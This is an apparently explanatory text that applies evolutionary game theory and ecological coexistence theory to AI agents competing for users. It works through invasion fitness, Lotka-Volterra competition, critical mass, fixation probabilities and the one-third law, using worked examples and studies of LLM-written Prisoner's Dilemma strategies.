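Growth compounds, so one very bad period can undo several good ones. Suppose a new agent's users grow by 50% in each of three periods, then a security failure drives away 80% of them in the fourth. Starting from 1,000, the number of users rises to 1,500, 2,250 and 3,375, then falls to 675. The agent ends with fewer users than it started with, even though the average of its growth factors (1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.2) is 1.175, which would suggest growth.

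The correct measure is the average of the logarithms:

(3 × ln 1.5 + ln 0.2) ÷ 4 ≈ −0.10

The agent loses about 9% of its users per period and dies out. If the failures came at random with the same frequency, a typical run would have about 2% of its starting users left after 40 periods, but the expected number would be more than 600 times the starting number because of a few very lucky runs. To survive, the agent would need to keep 30% of its users in the bad period instead of 20%. This sensitivity to rare disasters is one reason selection might favour safer agents.

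Spreading users across groups can reverse the result. Suppose there are two equal groups, failures strike them independently, and the remaining and new users are redistributed evenly after each period. Both groups then fail in the same period only one time in sixteen. Mean log growth rises to about 0.07, and the agent spreads at the same failure rate that eliminated it before. When users mostly stay in their group, the analyst needs to build a separate table for each period, like the one for retailers and delivery companies, and multiply the tables in order. Svardal, Rueffler and Hermisson (2014), in *A general condition for adaptive genetic polymorphism*, use this method for organisms that live in several patches of changing habitat.

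The launch date matters because conditions affect a newcomer's chances most while it has few users. Ripa and Dieckmann (2013) describe a result by Peischl and Kirkpatrick that the chance of invasion depends on the newcomer's average advantage over time, weighted toward the times when the newcomer is scarce. An agent that would grow in the long run can therefore fail if it launches just before a bad period.

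All these averages assume that good and bad periods recur without a lasting trend, which is why Svardal and colleagues exclude global warming from their model. The market for AI agents has strong trends, since models improve and prices fall, so a fitness estimate there soon becomes outdated.

### Mistakes that reverse the sign

When a trial lasts several months, it is easy to make the mistake of calculating the newcomer's fitness against an outdated version of the resident. Suppose the older agent would grow at 0.50 a month in an empty market and the newcomer at 0.60, and the two compete fully. The newcomer's fitness is 0.10. If the older agent's maker releases an update during the trial that raises its rate to 0.65, the newcomer's fitness falls to −0.05 once the update has spread, but the trial data would still show a successful invader.

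Payoffs from a simulation or a benchmark usually leave out the cost of switching. A new agent might save a retailer $50 a month, but if moving the records and retraining the staff costs $900 and the contract lasts a year, the retailer loses $25 a month by switching. The same cost discourages retailers from leaving after they have switched. An analyst who measured only how many customers the new agent kept would overestimate its fitness, because the cost also reduces recruitment.

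Growth measured after the newcomer has become common can have the opposite sign from invasion fitness. Maynard Smith and Price's Hawks invade Mice easily but decline whenever they exceed 57% of the population, so an observer who saw only that decline would wrongly conclude that they can't invade. Conversely, if an agent needs a critical mass, a launch discount may carry it past that point, and it may then grow even though it could never have spread from a few users. The analyst should use records from when the newcomer was rare, or estimate how its growth changes with its share and extend the trend back to a share near zero. Because a single small launch depends heavily on luck, several launches in separate markets give a better estimate, as long as the analyst counts the ones that failed.

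## Telling displacement from coexistence

Positive invasion fitness doesn't predict how far a newcomer will spread or what will happen to the older types. Suppose the new customer-service agent grows by 5% a month from a 1% share. Its early sales would look the same whether it went on to answer every call or stopped at 30% because the remaining retailers need something that only the older agent does.

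To tell displacement from coexistence, the analyst also has to run the two-way test in the other direction, asking whether the older agent can grow when the newcomer is the resident and only a few retailers still use the older one. That market doesn't exist yet, so the analyst has to work out its conditions from a model. If each type can grow while the other is resident, ecologists call this mutual invasibility.

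### Two competing types

The standard model is the pair of Lotka–Volterra equations, published in the 1920s. In this invented example, either agent would settle at 10,000 contracts if it had the market to itself. Let n₁ be the newcomer's contracts and n₂ the older agent's, both in units of 10,000.

Newcomer's growth rate = r₁ × (1 − n₁ − 0.6 n₂)

Older agent's growth rate = r₂ × (1 − n₂ − 0.8 n₁)

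Here r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates in an empty market. Each agent limits its own growth with a strength of 1. The cross-effect of 0.6 means that ten of the older agent's contracts slow the newcomer as much as six of the newcomer's own.

When the older agent is resident, n₂ is 1 and n₁ is close to 0, so the newcomer grows at a rate of 0.4 × r₁. When the newcomer is resident instead, the older agent grows at a rate of 0.2 × r₂. Both rates are positive, so the two coexist. They settle where both brackets equal zero, with the newcomer at 0.4 ÷ 0.52 = 0.77 and the older agent at 0.2 ÷ 0.52 = 0.38. That is about 7,700 contracts for the newcomer and 3,800 for the older agent. The total exceeds 10,000, as it would if each agent suited some retailers that the other did not.

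Now suppose the newcomer's maker adds a feature that the older agent's remaining customers wanted, which raises the second cross-effect from 0.8 to 1.1. The newcomer's growth when rare doesn't change, but the older agent would now shrink when rare, so the newcomer displaces it. The table adds two cases in which the older agent hinders the newcomer more strongly.

| Older agent's effect on newcomer | Newcomer's effect on older agent | Newcomer's growth when rare | Older agent's growth when rare | Outcome |
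|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.4 r₁ | +0.2 r₂ | Coexistence at 0.77 and 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | +0.4 r₁ | −0.1 r₂ | Newcomer displaces older agent |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 r₁ | +0.2 r₂ | Newcomer fails |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.2 r₁ | −0.1 r₂ | Depends on critical mass |

In the last case, if r₁ and r₂ are equal, the newcomer wins only if it starts with more than two-thirds of all contracts.

Doubling r₁ would double the newcomer's early growth rate without changing where the two agents settle in the first case, so rapid early growth is poor evidence of displacement. A slow decline in the older agent is also poor evidence of coexistence. In the second case, if r₂ is 0.5 a month, the older agent shrinks by only about 5% a month once the newcomer dominates, so each tenfold fall in its contracts takes almost four years.

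### Niche overlap and the fitness ratio

The ecologist Peter Chesson separated two influences that the cross-effects combine. Niche overlap, written ρ, measures how strongly the types compete with each other compared with how strongly each competes with its own kind. The fitness ratio, κ₁/κ₂, measures which type copes better with competition in general. It is a different quantity from invasion fitness, despite the name. Schreiber, Levine and colleagues (2023) give both formulas in *Does deterministic coexistence theory matter in a finite world*. If a₁₂ is the effect of type 2 on type 1, and a₁₁ is the effect of type 1 on itself, then:

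ρ = √(a₁₂ a₂₁ ÷ a₁₁ a₂₂)

κ₁/κ₂ = √(a₂₁ a₂₂ ÷ a₁₂ a₁₁)

The two types coexist when:

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

The left-hand inequality holds exactly when type 1 can invade, and the right-hand one exactly when type 2 can. In the first case above, ρ is √0.48 = 0.69 and the fitness ratio is √(0.8 ÷ 0.6) = 1.15. The ratio lies between 0.69 and 1.44, so the agents coexist. Raising the second cross-effect to 1.1 increases ρ to 0.81 and the ratio to 1.35. The ratio now exceeds the upper limit of 1.23, so the older agent is displaced.

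Separating the fitness ratio from overlap is useful because competitors can change one without the other. If the two makers copied each other's features until both cross-effects had risen by a quarter, to 0.75 and 1.0, the fitness ratio would stay at 1.15, but the upper limit for coexistence would also fall to 1.15. The older agent would then be on the edge of displacement, although neither product had gained on the other. Matching a rival's price brings the fitness ratio closer to 1 but doesn't reduce overlap. If retailers regard the two agents as interchangeable, ρ is close to 1 and even a slight disadvantage eventually leads to displacement.

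### What lets agents coexist

In a large class of models, the number of types that can coexist at a steady level is at most the number of independent factors limiting their growth. Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues (2025), who review this result in *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*, note that these factors can be predators or features of the landscape as well as resources. They also warn that the factors are hard to identify in practice because many rise and fall together.

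For agents, the most obvious separate factor is the task. Suppose one agent handles refunds cheaply and another is better at disputed payments. As the refund agent spreads, it uses up the demand for refunds first, so its growth slows more than its rival's. Regulation can have the same effect. If hospitals may use only agents that run on the hospitals' own computers, an agent sold only as an online service can't take that business, however good it becomes. Languages and industries divide users in much the same way.

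A cheap agent and an expensive one can coexist if small shops want low prices and large chains want guarantees. If all retailers have the same priorities, the price difference only determines which agent displaces the other. The test for any proposed cause of coexistence is whether it makes each type limit its own growth more than the other's.

Customers may also use several agents at once, as people do with consumer apps. Suppose 1,000 retailers keep the older agent and add the newcomer as a backup that takes a fifth of their calls. The older agent keeps all 1,000 contracts but loses a fifth of its calls, so an analyst who counted only contracts would miss the competition.

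Changing conditions can also allow types to coexist. In a chemostat with a constant flow, the species that can live on the least nutrient excludes all the others. *Permanence via invasion graphs* (Hofbauer and Schreiber, 2022) analyses three species in a chemostat whose flow rate rose and fell around an average of 0.4675. All three persisted when the rate swung by 0.3 in each direction. A swing of 0.325 eliminated the third species, a swing of 0.275 eliminated the second, and at 0.2 only the third survived. A market with seasonal peaks might likewise support several agent types, but this example suggests that the range of conditions allowing it can be narrow.

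### Critical mass

Many software products become more useful as more people use them, which economists call a network effect. Agents that deal with other agents are especially likely to have one because they need a shared protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages. A new agent type with a better protocol may have no other agents to exchange messages with.

Suppose businesses' agents negotiate in random pairs. Two agents on the old protocol earn 5 points each per deal, and two on the new one earn 6 each. Agents in a mismatched pair earn 2 each, because staff have to step in. The first business to adopt the new protocol earns 2 while everyone else earns 5, so it switches back. If a share p of businesses has adopted the new protocol, they earn 6p + 2(1 − p) on average, and the others earn 5(1 − p) + 2p. These averages are equal at p = 3/7, so the new protocol spreads only if its share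 starts above about 43%. The same calculation gives the threshold for language-model agents once someone has measured their payoffs.

The maker can lower this threshold by having the new agent support both protocols. If that lowers its payoff by 0.2 points per deal, the new agent earns 4.8 with old agents and 5.8 with its own kind, while old agents always earn 5. The critical share then falls to 20%, and without the reduction in payoff there would be no threshold.

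Adopters who deal mainly with each other need a much smaller share of the whole market. A small group using only the new protocol does better than the surrounding businesses if more than three-quarters of its members' deals are within the group. A retail chain and its regular suppliers might meet that condition with 1% of the market. An estimate based on random encounters would miss this possibility, so an analyst should ask which businesses would adopt together.

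Two types that fail the two-way test may still coexist at moderate shares, even if one or both would die out when rare. Clark and colleagues distinguish between systems that recover only from small disturbances and systems that also recover from large ones. Mutual invasibility tests for the second kind. An agent with 30% of a market might hold that share for years because enough firms write connectors for it. If a security failure cut its share to 3%, those firms might stop, and the agent would never recover. The Lotka-Volterra equations for two types can't produce this pattern because they assume each additional contract has the same effect as the one before.

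### When invasion implies replacement

The analyst can often skip the second test when the types are very similar. Dercole and Geritz (2016) proved in *Unfolding the resident–invader dynamics of similar strategies* that if two types differ only slightly in one trait, a successful invader generally replaces the resident, unless the trait is near a singular strategy. Geritz and others had proved versions of this result earlier.

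The reason is that if a small trait change in one direction raises fitness, the reverse change lowers it. Let G be the selection gradient, the rate at which invasion fitness changes as the trait moves away from the resident's value. If the newcomer's trait is larger by a small amount d, its invasion fitness is approximately G × d. If the roles are exchanged, the difference is −d, so the former resident's invasion fitness is approximately −G × d. The same type therefore has the advantage whichever one is common. Dercole and Geritz showed that it also keeps the advantage at every share in between. The total number of users adjusts quickly while the shares of two similar types change slowly, so the analyst can follow the shares alone.

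This argument weakens as the difference grows. Suppose a ten-point scale records how much an agent does without asking the retailer, and that a newcomer's fitness is:

s = 0.02d + 0.01d²

The first term is the general advantage of doing more, and the second is the advantage of differing from the resident in either direction. A newcomer half a point higher has a fitness of 0.0125, and the former resident would have a fitness of −0.0075, so the newcomer replaces it. A newcomer four points higher has a fitness of 0.24 and grows much faster at first, but the former resident would have a fitness of +0.08, so it survives.

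Near a singular strategy, G is close to zero, and even slight differences between types can lead to outcomes other than replacement. Dercole and Geritz found that competition there generally works as in the Lotka-Volterra equations. One type may win, the two may coexist, or each may keep the other out. Coexistence between such similar types can lead to evolutionary branching, in which their descendants become increasingly different. Jacobs (2020), in *Strategy dynamics*, also treats replacement as the rule for small steps in Lotka-Volterra communities, although a single invasion can occasionally eliminate several residents.

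Dercole and Geritz assume a constant environment, a population that has settled down, and individuals that differ in a single trait. A minor update to a customer-service agent may nearly meet these assumptions. But a new release often changes the model, the tools and the price together, and their result is then no reason to expect replacement. Similarity also has to be measured in behaviour, because changing one sentence in a system prompt can double the number of refunds an agent grants, while rewriting its code for speed may leave its decisions the same.

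A newcomer that invades successfully may still lose to the original resident. *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) cites a case that Mylius and Diekmann called "the resident strikes back". The resident population has two stable states. The newcomer can grow in one of them, but its growth shifts the resident into the other, where the newcomer can't survive. Metz and colleagues regarded exceptions to the two-way test as contrived, but a price war could work like this. Established suppliers charge high prices until a newcomer gains customers, then cut prices and keep them low after the newcomer has gone. The analyst should test a newcomer against the suppliers' likely response as well as their current prices.

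### Three or more types

With three agent types, the outcome can be uncertain even when every resident is vulnerable to invasion. Suppose agent A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. If only one of them is in the market, the agent that beats it can always invade. Whether all three last depends on the size of the growth rates. If each agent grows at 0.3 when rare against the one it beats and shrinks at 0.2 when rare against the one that beats it, all three persist. If the rates are 0.2 and 0.3 instead, the market swings between near-monopolies that become longer and more complete, until chance removes one agent. The agent it used to beat then eliminates the other, so if A disappears first, B eliminates C.

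Hofbauer and Schreiber worked out when the analyst can ignore the size of the rates and use only their signs. Their method has three steps:

1. List every set of types that could persist together with at least one type missing, including the empty set.
2. For each set, calculate whether each missing type would grow when rare.
3. Draw an arrow from one set to another if every type that the second set adds can invade the first, and no type that it drops can invade the second.

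The result is an invasion graph, a map of the possible changes in the community. If no path of arrows leads back to its starting point, all the types can persist together exactly when every incomplete set can be invaded by at least one missing type. Hofbauer and Schreiber define persistence strictly, as permanence, which means that from any starting point with all types present, the numbers of every type eventually stay above some fixed minimum. If the graph contains a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors, the analyst must again consider the size of the rates.

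One of their examples has five competing types. When type 1 enters a community of types 2, 3 and 4, it eliminates 3 and 4. Type 5 can then join types 1 and 2, after which 3 and 4 can both return and all five coexist. An analyst who tested only the first invasion would have wrongly concluded that types 3 and 4 were permanently displaced. In a second example, the community can end up as types 1, 2 and 5 or as types 1, 3 and 4. None of the missing types can invade either group, so the order of arrival can determine which one forms.

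A third type can also turn a contest with a critical mass, where each type excludes the other when common, into coexistence. Hofbauer and Schreiber modelled two prey species in such a contest, together with a predator that switches to whichever is more abundant. If each prey species has a cross-effect of 1.2 on the other, all three species coexist when the predator's attack rate is more than 2.2 times its death rate. Earlier work had found that predators that don't switch can't make such prey coexist. Fraudsters who concentrate on the most widely used agent could similarly keep two incompatible agents in a market that one would otherwise take over.

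A newcomer's growth when rare is a poor guide to how many existing types will be lost. *Understanding the invader-driven replicator dynamics* (2025) studies communities in which a single number describes each type's ability to invade. It shows that a newcomer cannot enter if its number is below the residents' mean invasion fitness. A newcomer above that threshold can enter, sometimes even if it is weaker than every resident, and a strong one may remove several residents at once. *Invasions of ecological communities* (2021) proposes predicting the long-term damage from features of both the resident community and the invader.

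### How far to trust growth when rare

Pande, Fung and colleagues (2020) raised a more basic objection in *Mean growth rate when rare is not a reliable metric for persistence*, which is that mean growth leaves out the random swings in a population's numbers. Some environmental variation raises a type's mean growth when rare but also enlarges those swings, so the type can become more likely to die out even as its mean growth increases.

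Two of the same researchers and a colleague later provided a way to calculate the effect. Pande, Tsubery and Shnerb (2022), in *Quantifying invasibility*, derived a formula for the chance that a newcomer starting with n users reaches m users before it dies out, when fluctuations are fairly small:

P = [1 − (1 + nR)^Q] ÷ [1 − (1 + mR)^Q]

R = Vₑ ÷ V_d and Q = 1 − 2E ÷ Vₑ

E is the average growth per user in each period. V_d is the variance from individual luck, such as one shop closing, and Vₑ is the variance from events that affect all users at once, such as a security failure.

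Suppose two agents each start with 50 users, need 1,000 to be established, and have a V_d of 1. The first grows by an average of 5% a period and has a Vₑ of 0.02. The second grows by an average of 10% and has a Vₑ of 0.10. On a log scale, which allows for compounding, their growth rates fall to roughly 0.04 and 0.05. The second agent still grows faster, but it has only an 84% chance of becoming established, compared with 94% for the first.

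In *Technical Comment on Pande et al. (2020)*, Ellner, Snyder and colleagues (2020) accepted the facts but thought Pande and colleagues had overstated what followed from them. Their simulations used a lottery model, in which species compete for a fixed number of sites and a weighted random draw fills each vacancy. Greater variation between years raised the weaker species' growth when rare from 0.06 to 0.39, but the species also fell to low numbers faster and more often, which matches the original objection. Coexistence time rose steeply with the number of sites if growth when rare was positive, but barely rose if it was negative. The sign of growth when rare therefore indicates whether a type can last in a large population.

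Pande, Fung and colleagues (2020) replied in *Invasion growth rate and its relevance to persistence*. They agreed that the sign of the invasion growth rate is informative but doubted that its magnitude adds much. Schreiber and colleagues' plant study suggests that the magnitude does add something. They fitted a competition model to field measurements of 18 annual plants in California and simulated how long 90 pairs of species would coexist. In 82 pairs, one species couldn't grow when rare, and most of those pairs lasted less than five years. The other eight generally lasted for decades to millennia, even in small communities. Among seven of these eight, the lower of the two invasion growth rates explained 60% of the variation in coexistence times. Growth rates and the population sizes at which the species settled together explained more than 99%.

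These times come from simulations, because field studies of a meadow can't run for a thousand years, but they give the analyst a second number to check. In the first Lotka-Volterra case, the older agent settles at half the newcomer's size and, if r₁ and r₂ are equal, also recovers more slowly. It is therefore more likely to disappear in a run of bad luck, even though the two-way test predicts coexistence.

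How much the magnitude of the growth rate matters also depends on how many chances a newcomer gets. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (2022) argues that the magnitude matters for whether a particular group of individuals will invade, and the sign for whether a lost population will eventually re-establish. A start-up with money for a single launch needs to know its chance of success, while a large company that can relaunch the same agent every few months mainly needs to know whether the growth rate is above zero.

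## Testing a new agent type in simulated populations

Before a release, nobody knows what a new agent will earn against the agents already in use. A developer can estimate this by letting the agents deal with each other in a simulation. The procedure has five steps:

1. Define the types and generate many examples of each, because the same prompt can produce different behaviour each time.
2. Let every type deal with every other type, and with its own kind, many times.
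3. Enter the average earnings in a payoff matrix.
4. Apply the payoff rule in both directions, first with the old type as resident and then with the new one.
5. Simulate a population of realistic size, starting with only a few newcomers, and count how often they take over.

Developers may be tempted to skip the matches within each type, but the payoff rule can't be applied without them.

### The original experiment

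Willis and colleagues developed this approach for language models in their 2025 study of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. For each style of prompt, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, and ChatGPT-4o converted them all into code. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds. If both players cooperated in a round, they earned 3 points each, and if both betrayed, they earned 1 each. If only one betrayed, it earned 5 and the other earned nothing.

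The prompts came in three styles. "Default" described the game directly. "Refine" also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy. "Prose" disguised the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, and had the model adapt its plan to the game afterwards.

Each attitude was a type in the simulated population, and each agent drew one of its attitude's 25 strategies at random before every match. The population changed by a Moran process, a standard model of selection in a population of fixed size. Every agent played every other, and its total payoff was its fitness. The simulation then copied one agent, chosen with a probability proportional to fitness, and the copy replaced an agent chosen at random. This repeated until all the agents had the same attitude.

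Willis and colleagues used 12 agents and ran each simulation 100 times. Some runs began with four aggressive, four cooperative and four neutral agents, and others with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents. If attitude made no difference, aggressive agents would win 33% of the runs that began with equal numbers and 67% of the runs that began with an aggressive majority. With ChatGPT-4o and the Default prompt, they won 14% and 66%, respectively.

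The outcome behind the 66% was decided largely by chance, because the simulation happened to start almost exactly where no attitude had an advantage. At the start, the average payoffs from an agent's eleven matches added up to 21.37 points a round for an aggressive agent, 21.38 for a cooperative one and 21.37 for a neutral one. In a large population with the published payoffs, cooperators would need a critical mass of only about 22%, and a third of these agents were cooperative or neutral. But an agent can't play against itself, and with only 12 agents that is enough to remove the advantage cooperators would otherwise have had.

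### Four newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study again used 75 strategies for each model and prompt style, and populations of 12, but ran each condition 500 times. Each provider's own model converted its strategies into code. In the runs with noise, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, to represent mistakes and misunderstandings.

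The table gives the percentage of runs that aggressive agents won. The two columns of leads are calculated from the published payoffs, assuming no noise, and do not appear in the paper. Each lead is the payoff rule's result in points per round, so a newcomer with a positive lead can invade a large population.

| Model and prompt | Lead of an aggressor among cooperators | Lead of a cooperator among aggressors | Aggressive wins from 4 of 12 | The same with noise | Aggressive wins from 8 of 12 | The same with noise |
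|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Default | −1.089 | +0.890 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Prose | −1.083 | +0.265 | 5% | 28% | 32% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Refine | −0.177 | +0.340 | 23% | 29% | 59% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Default | −1.756 | +0.007 | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prose | −0.778 | −0.305 | 24% | 40% | 65% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Refine | −0.710 | −0.016 | 21% | 36% | 56% | 73% |
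| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Default | −0.598 | +0.405 | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Prose | −1.008 | −0.307 | 19% | 36% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Refine | −0.280 | +0.100 | 27% | 32% | 62% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Default | −1.921 | +0.057 | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Prose | −0.519 | +0.412 | 12% | 31% | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Refine | −1.419 | +0.277 | 4% | 25% | 28% | 60% |

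Cooperative agents can invade aggressive ones in nine of the twelve rows, and aggressive agents can't invade cooperative ones in any, so cooperation displaces aggression in those nine. In the other three, cooperators need a critical mass to displace aggressive agents. That is about 28% of the population for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the Prose prompt, 23% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with Prose and 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with Refine.

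An aggressor can outscore every opponent it meets and still fail to invade. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Prose prompt, an aggressor earns 1.796 points a round against a cooperator, which earns 0.985. But two cooperators playing each other earn 2.574 each, so an aggressor entering a population of cooperators scores less than they do.

Some of the leads are too small to trust. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead of 0.007 with the Default prompt might change sign if the model wrote another 25 strategies. The calculation also leaves out neutral agents, because the paper does not report what they earn.

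Zúñiga Bolívar emphasises that cooperative agents won most often in ten of the twelve balanced conditions without noise. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because neutral agents also mostly cooperate and the two types often won nearly the same number of runs. With Claude and the Default prompt, each type won 49% of runs. The low number of wins by aggressive agents is more informative.

A second study, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1, using GPT-5.4 Mini to convert all the strategies. The same calculation gives a similar pattern. Aggressors can't invade in any of the twelve rows. Cooperators can invade in eight, and in the other four they can invade only if their share of the population exceeds a threshold. The highest threshold is about 29%, for GLM-5.1 with the Prose prompt. The lowest is 0.05%, for Qwen3-Max with the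 Default prompt, where a lone cooperator earns 0.999, practically the same as the 1.000 earned by the resident aggressors.

### What noise changes

Noise increased aggressive wins in all twelve balanced conditions of the first study. This may be because noise gives aggressors an advantage. Willis and colleagues suggest that it can disguise aggression, because the victim can't tell a deliberate betrayal from an accident. Alternatively, noise may make all the attitudes earn similar amounts, so that chance decides more of the runs.

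The payoffs from the 2025 study support the second explanation. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Refine prompt, an aggressor among cooperators earned 0.68 points less than the cooperators when there was no noise, but only 0.03 points less when there was. The share of runs from a balanced start that aggressors won rose from 16% without noise to 37% with it, close to the 33% expected by chance. Aggressors had no payoff advantage in any of the study's noisy conditions.

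Zúñiga Bolívar's first study doesn't report payoffs under noise, but noise also moves most of its results towards the starting shares. When aggressors began with eight of the twelve places, noise raised their wins to between 52% and 77%, and only three of the twelve results exceeded their starting share of 67%. Chance probably doesn't explain everything, because in the study of Chinese models, aggressors using Qwen3-Max and the Default prompt won 44% of 500 noisy runs from a balanced start, which is too far above the 33% expected by chance to be luck.

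Developers should measure the payoff matrix again under realistic errors, because a negotiating agent that does well when every message arrives correctly may lose most of its advantage when some orders are misread.

### The chance that one newcomer takes over

Fixation probability is the chance that one type eventually makes up the whole population. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (2026) estimates it for customers with different habits of switching queues, by running the same Moran process 2,000 times and counting how often each type takes over. With two types, the analyst can calculate it exactly. If all N agents are equally fit, each has the same chance of being the ancestor of the final population, so a lone newcomer's chance is 1/N, or 8.3% in a population of 12.

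The Prose row for Gemini 2.5 Flash shows how payoffs change that figure. Let a = 2.574 and b = 0.985 be what a cooperator earns from another cooperator and from an aggressor. Let c = 1.796 and d = 1.290 be what an aggressor earns from a cooperator and from another aggressor. When i of the N agents are cooperators, their total payoffs are:

Each cooperator: a(i − 1) + b(N − i)

Each aggressor: ci + d(N − i − 1)

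The number of cooperators changes by at most one at each step. Let Rᵢ be the aggressor's total divided by the cooperator's, which is also the odds that the next change is a loss for the cooperators instead of a gain. The chance that a lone cooperator takes over is then:

1 ÷ (1 + R₁ + R₁R₂ + … + R₁R₂…Rₙ₋₁), where n = N

With 12 agents, R₁ is 14.696 ÷ 10.835 = 1.36, so a single cooperator is more likely to die out than to increase to two. The ratio falls below 1 once there are five cooperators. The full sum is 16.48, so the chance of a takeover is 1 ÷ 16.48 = 6.1%, less than the 8.3% (1 ÷ 12) for a neutral type. A single aggressor among cooperators has an even lower chance of taking over, 3.4%.

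If four of the 12 agents are cooperators at the start, the same method gives cooperators a 36% chance of winning and aggressors a 64% chance. In Zúñiga Bolívar's simulation, where two of those four agents were neutral instead, aggressors won 65% of the time. Most of the simulation's result could therefore have been calculated from the payoff matrix.

#### The one-third law

These figures assume that payoffs have their full effect on who gets copied. In practice people also change agents for unrelated reasons, such as a new manager's preference. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) represents this with a selection intensity ε between 0 and 1:

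Fitness = 1 − ε + ε × payoff

At ε = 1, fitness equals payoff, as in the experiments of Willis and colleagues. At ε = 0, payoffs have no effect. Selection is weak when ε is close to 0.

Under weak selection, a lone newcomer's chance of taking over exceeds 1/N if its lead over the residents, averaged across all stages of a takeover, is positive. The early stages count for more because a newcomer that fails early never reaches the later ones. The stage with i newcomers has a weight of N − i, so the weighted average stage is i = (N + 1) ÷ 3. The lead changes by the same amount with each additional newcomer, so the average lead equals the lead at that stage.

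In a large population of N agents, (N + 1) ÷ 3 is about one third of the agents. This gives the one-third law, which Martin Nowak and colleagues published in 2004. When two types each resist invasion when common, selection favours takeover by a single newcomer if its critical mass is below one third of the population. The 28% threshold for Gemini 2.5 Flash meets this condition.

In a small population the analyst has to use (N + 1) ÷ 3 itself. Substituting it for i in the two payoff totals and multiplying by 3 gives the condition:

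a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4)

With the payoffs for Gemini 2.5 Flash, this becomes:

2.574(N − 2) + 0.985(2N − 1) > 1.796(N + 1) + 1.290(2N − 4)

4.544N − 6.133 > 4.376N − 3.364

0.168N > 2.769

N > 16.5

A single cooperator therefore beats the neutral chance only in populations of 17 or more. As a check, a population of 17 has six cooperators at the average stage of the invasion. Each cooperator then earns 5 × 2.574 + 11 × 0.985 = 23.705 from its sixteen matches, and each aggressor earns 6 × 1.796 + 10 × 1.290 = 23.676. Cooperators do worse in smaller populations because a cooperator cannot play itself, so it has one fewer cooperator to play than an aggressor does, and one partner is a larger share of a small group.

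A cooperator can beat the neutral chance and still be unlikely to win. With 17 agents, the neutral chance is only 5.9%, and under weak selection the cooperator's chance is barely higher. The law doesn't hold when people respond strongly to payoffs. With fitness equal to payoff, a lone cooperator's chance in a population of 100 is below 0.1%, compared with a neutral 1%, because cooperators would have to pass the 28% threshold by luck alone.

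Simulating a small population can also hide whether a type can invade from rarity. In the 12-agent simulations that began with eight aggressors, aggressors won 65% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Prose and 59% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Refine. Despite these similar win rates, cooperators can invade from rarity only with Claude and Refine. With those payoffs, a lone cooperator has a 13% chance of taking over a population of 12 and about a 12% chance with 100. A developer who expects thousands of users should simulate thousands of agents or calculate the result from the payoffs.

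### Ranking many types

When there are many types, α-Rank can combine the pairwise results using fixation probabilities. Omidshafiei and colleagues applied this method to agents playing Go, soccer and chess. It assumes that new types arrive so rarely that each one has either taken over or disappeared before the next arrives. The population therefore consists of a single type almost all the time and occasionally switches to another.

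*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) makes the same assumption about people who copy each other's strategies while dealing with AI agents whose strategies are fixed. Each uniform population is a state in a Markov chain, where the chance of the next move depends only on the present state. The chance of moving between states depends on the fixation probability of a single newcomer. α-Rank orders the types by the share of time the population spends in each state in the long run.

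As an example, the table gives the chance that a single newcomer takes over a population of 12, calculated from the 2025 payoffs for ChatGPT-4o with the Default prompt, with fitness equal to payoff.

| Resident | Aggressive newcomer | Cooperative newcomer | Neutral newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | – | 8.6% | 7.4% |
| Cooperative | 2.8% | – | 8.2% |
| Neutral | 4.1% | 8.4% | – |

If each of the two missing attitudes is equally likely to arrive next, the population is cooperative 43% of the time, neutral 39% and aggressive 18%. In Willis and colleagues' balanced simulations, 53% of runs ended cooperative, 33% neutral and 14% aggressive. The order is the same, but the percentages measure different things because the simulations stopped as soon as one attitude had taken over the population.

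α-Rank suits types that replace each other. It can mislead when types coexist, because a mixture of two types that each recover when rare may last far longer than the interval between releases. The analyst should run the two-way test on every pair first, and simulate mixed populations directly wherever both types can invade.

### Other ways of simulating selection

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested models that chose each move as they played. Its tournaments mixed OpenAI and Google models with ten classic strategies, such as Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, so a model couldn't plan a betrayal for the last round. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against betrayal. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which hurt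 them in hostile populations. Anthropic's Claude, which joined one tournament, was the most forgiving.

The models in these tournaments, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old, and each of the four main conditions ran only once. The selection rule was also insensitive to small advantages. Each type began with two of the 24 places, and its number of copies in the next phase was its current number times the square of its score relative to the average, rounded. A type with two copies therefore needed a score about 12% above average to reach three, as 2 × 1.12² is 2.51. A newcomer with a real 5% advantage would usually have stayed at two copies.

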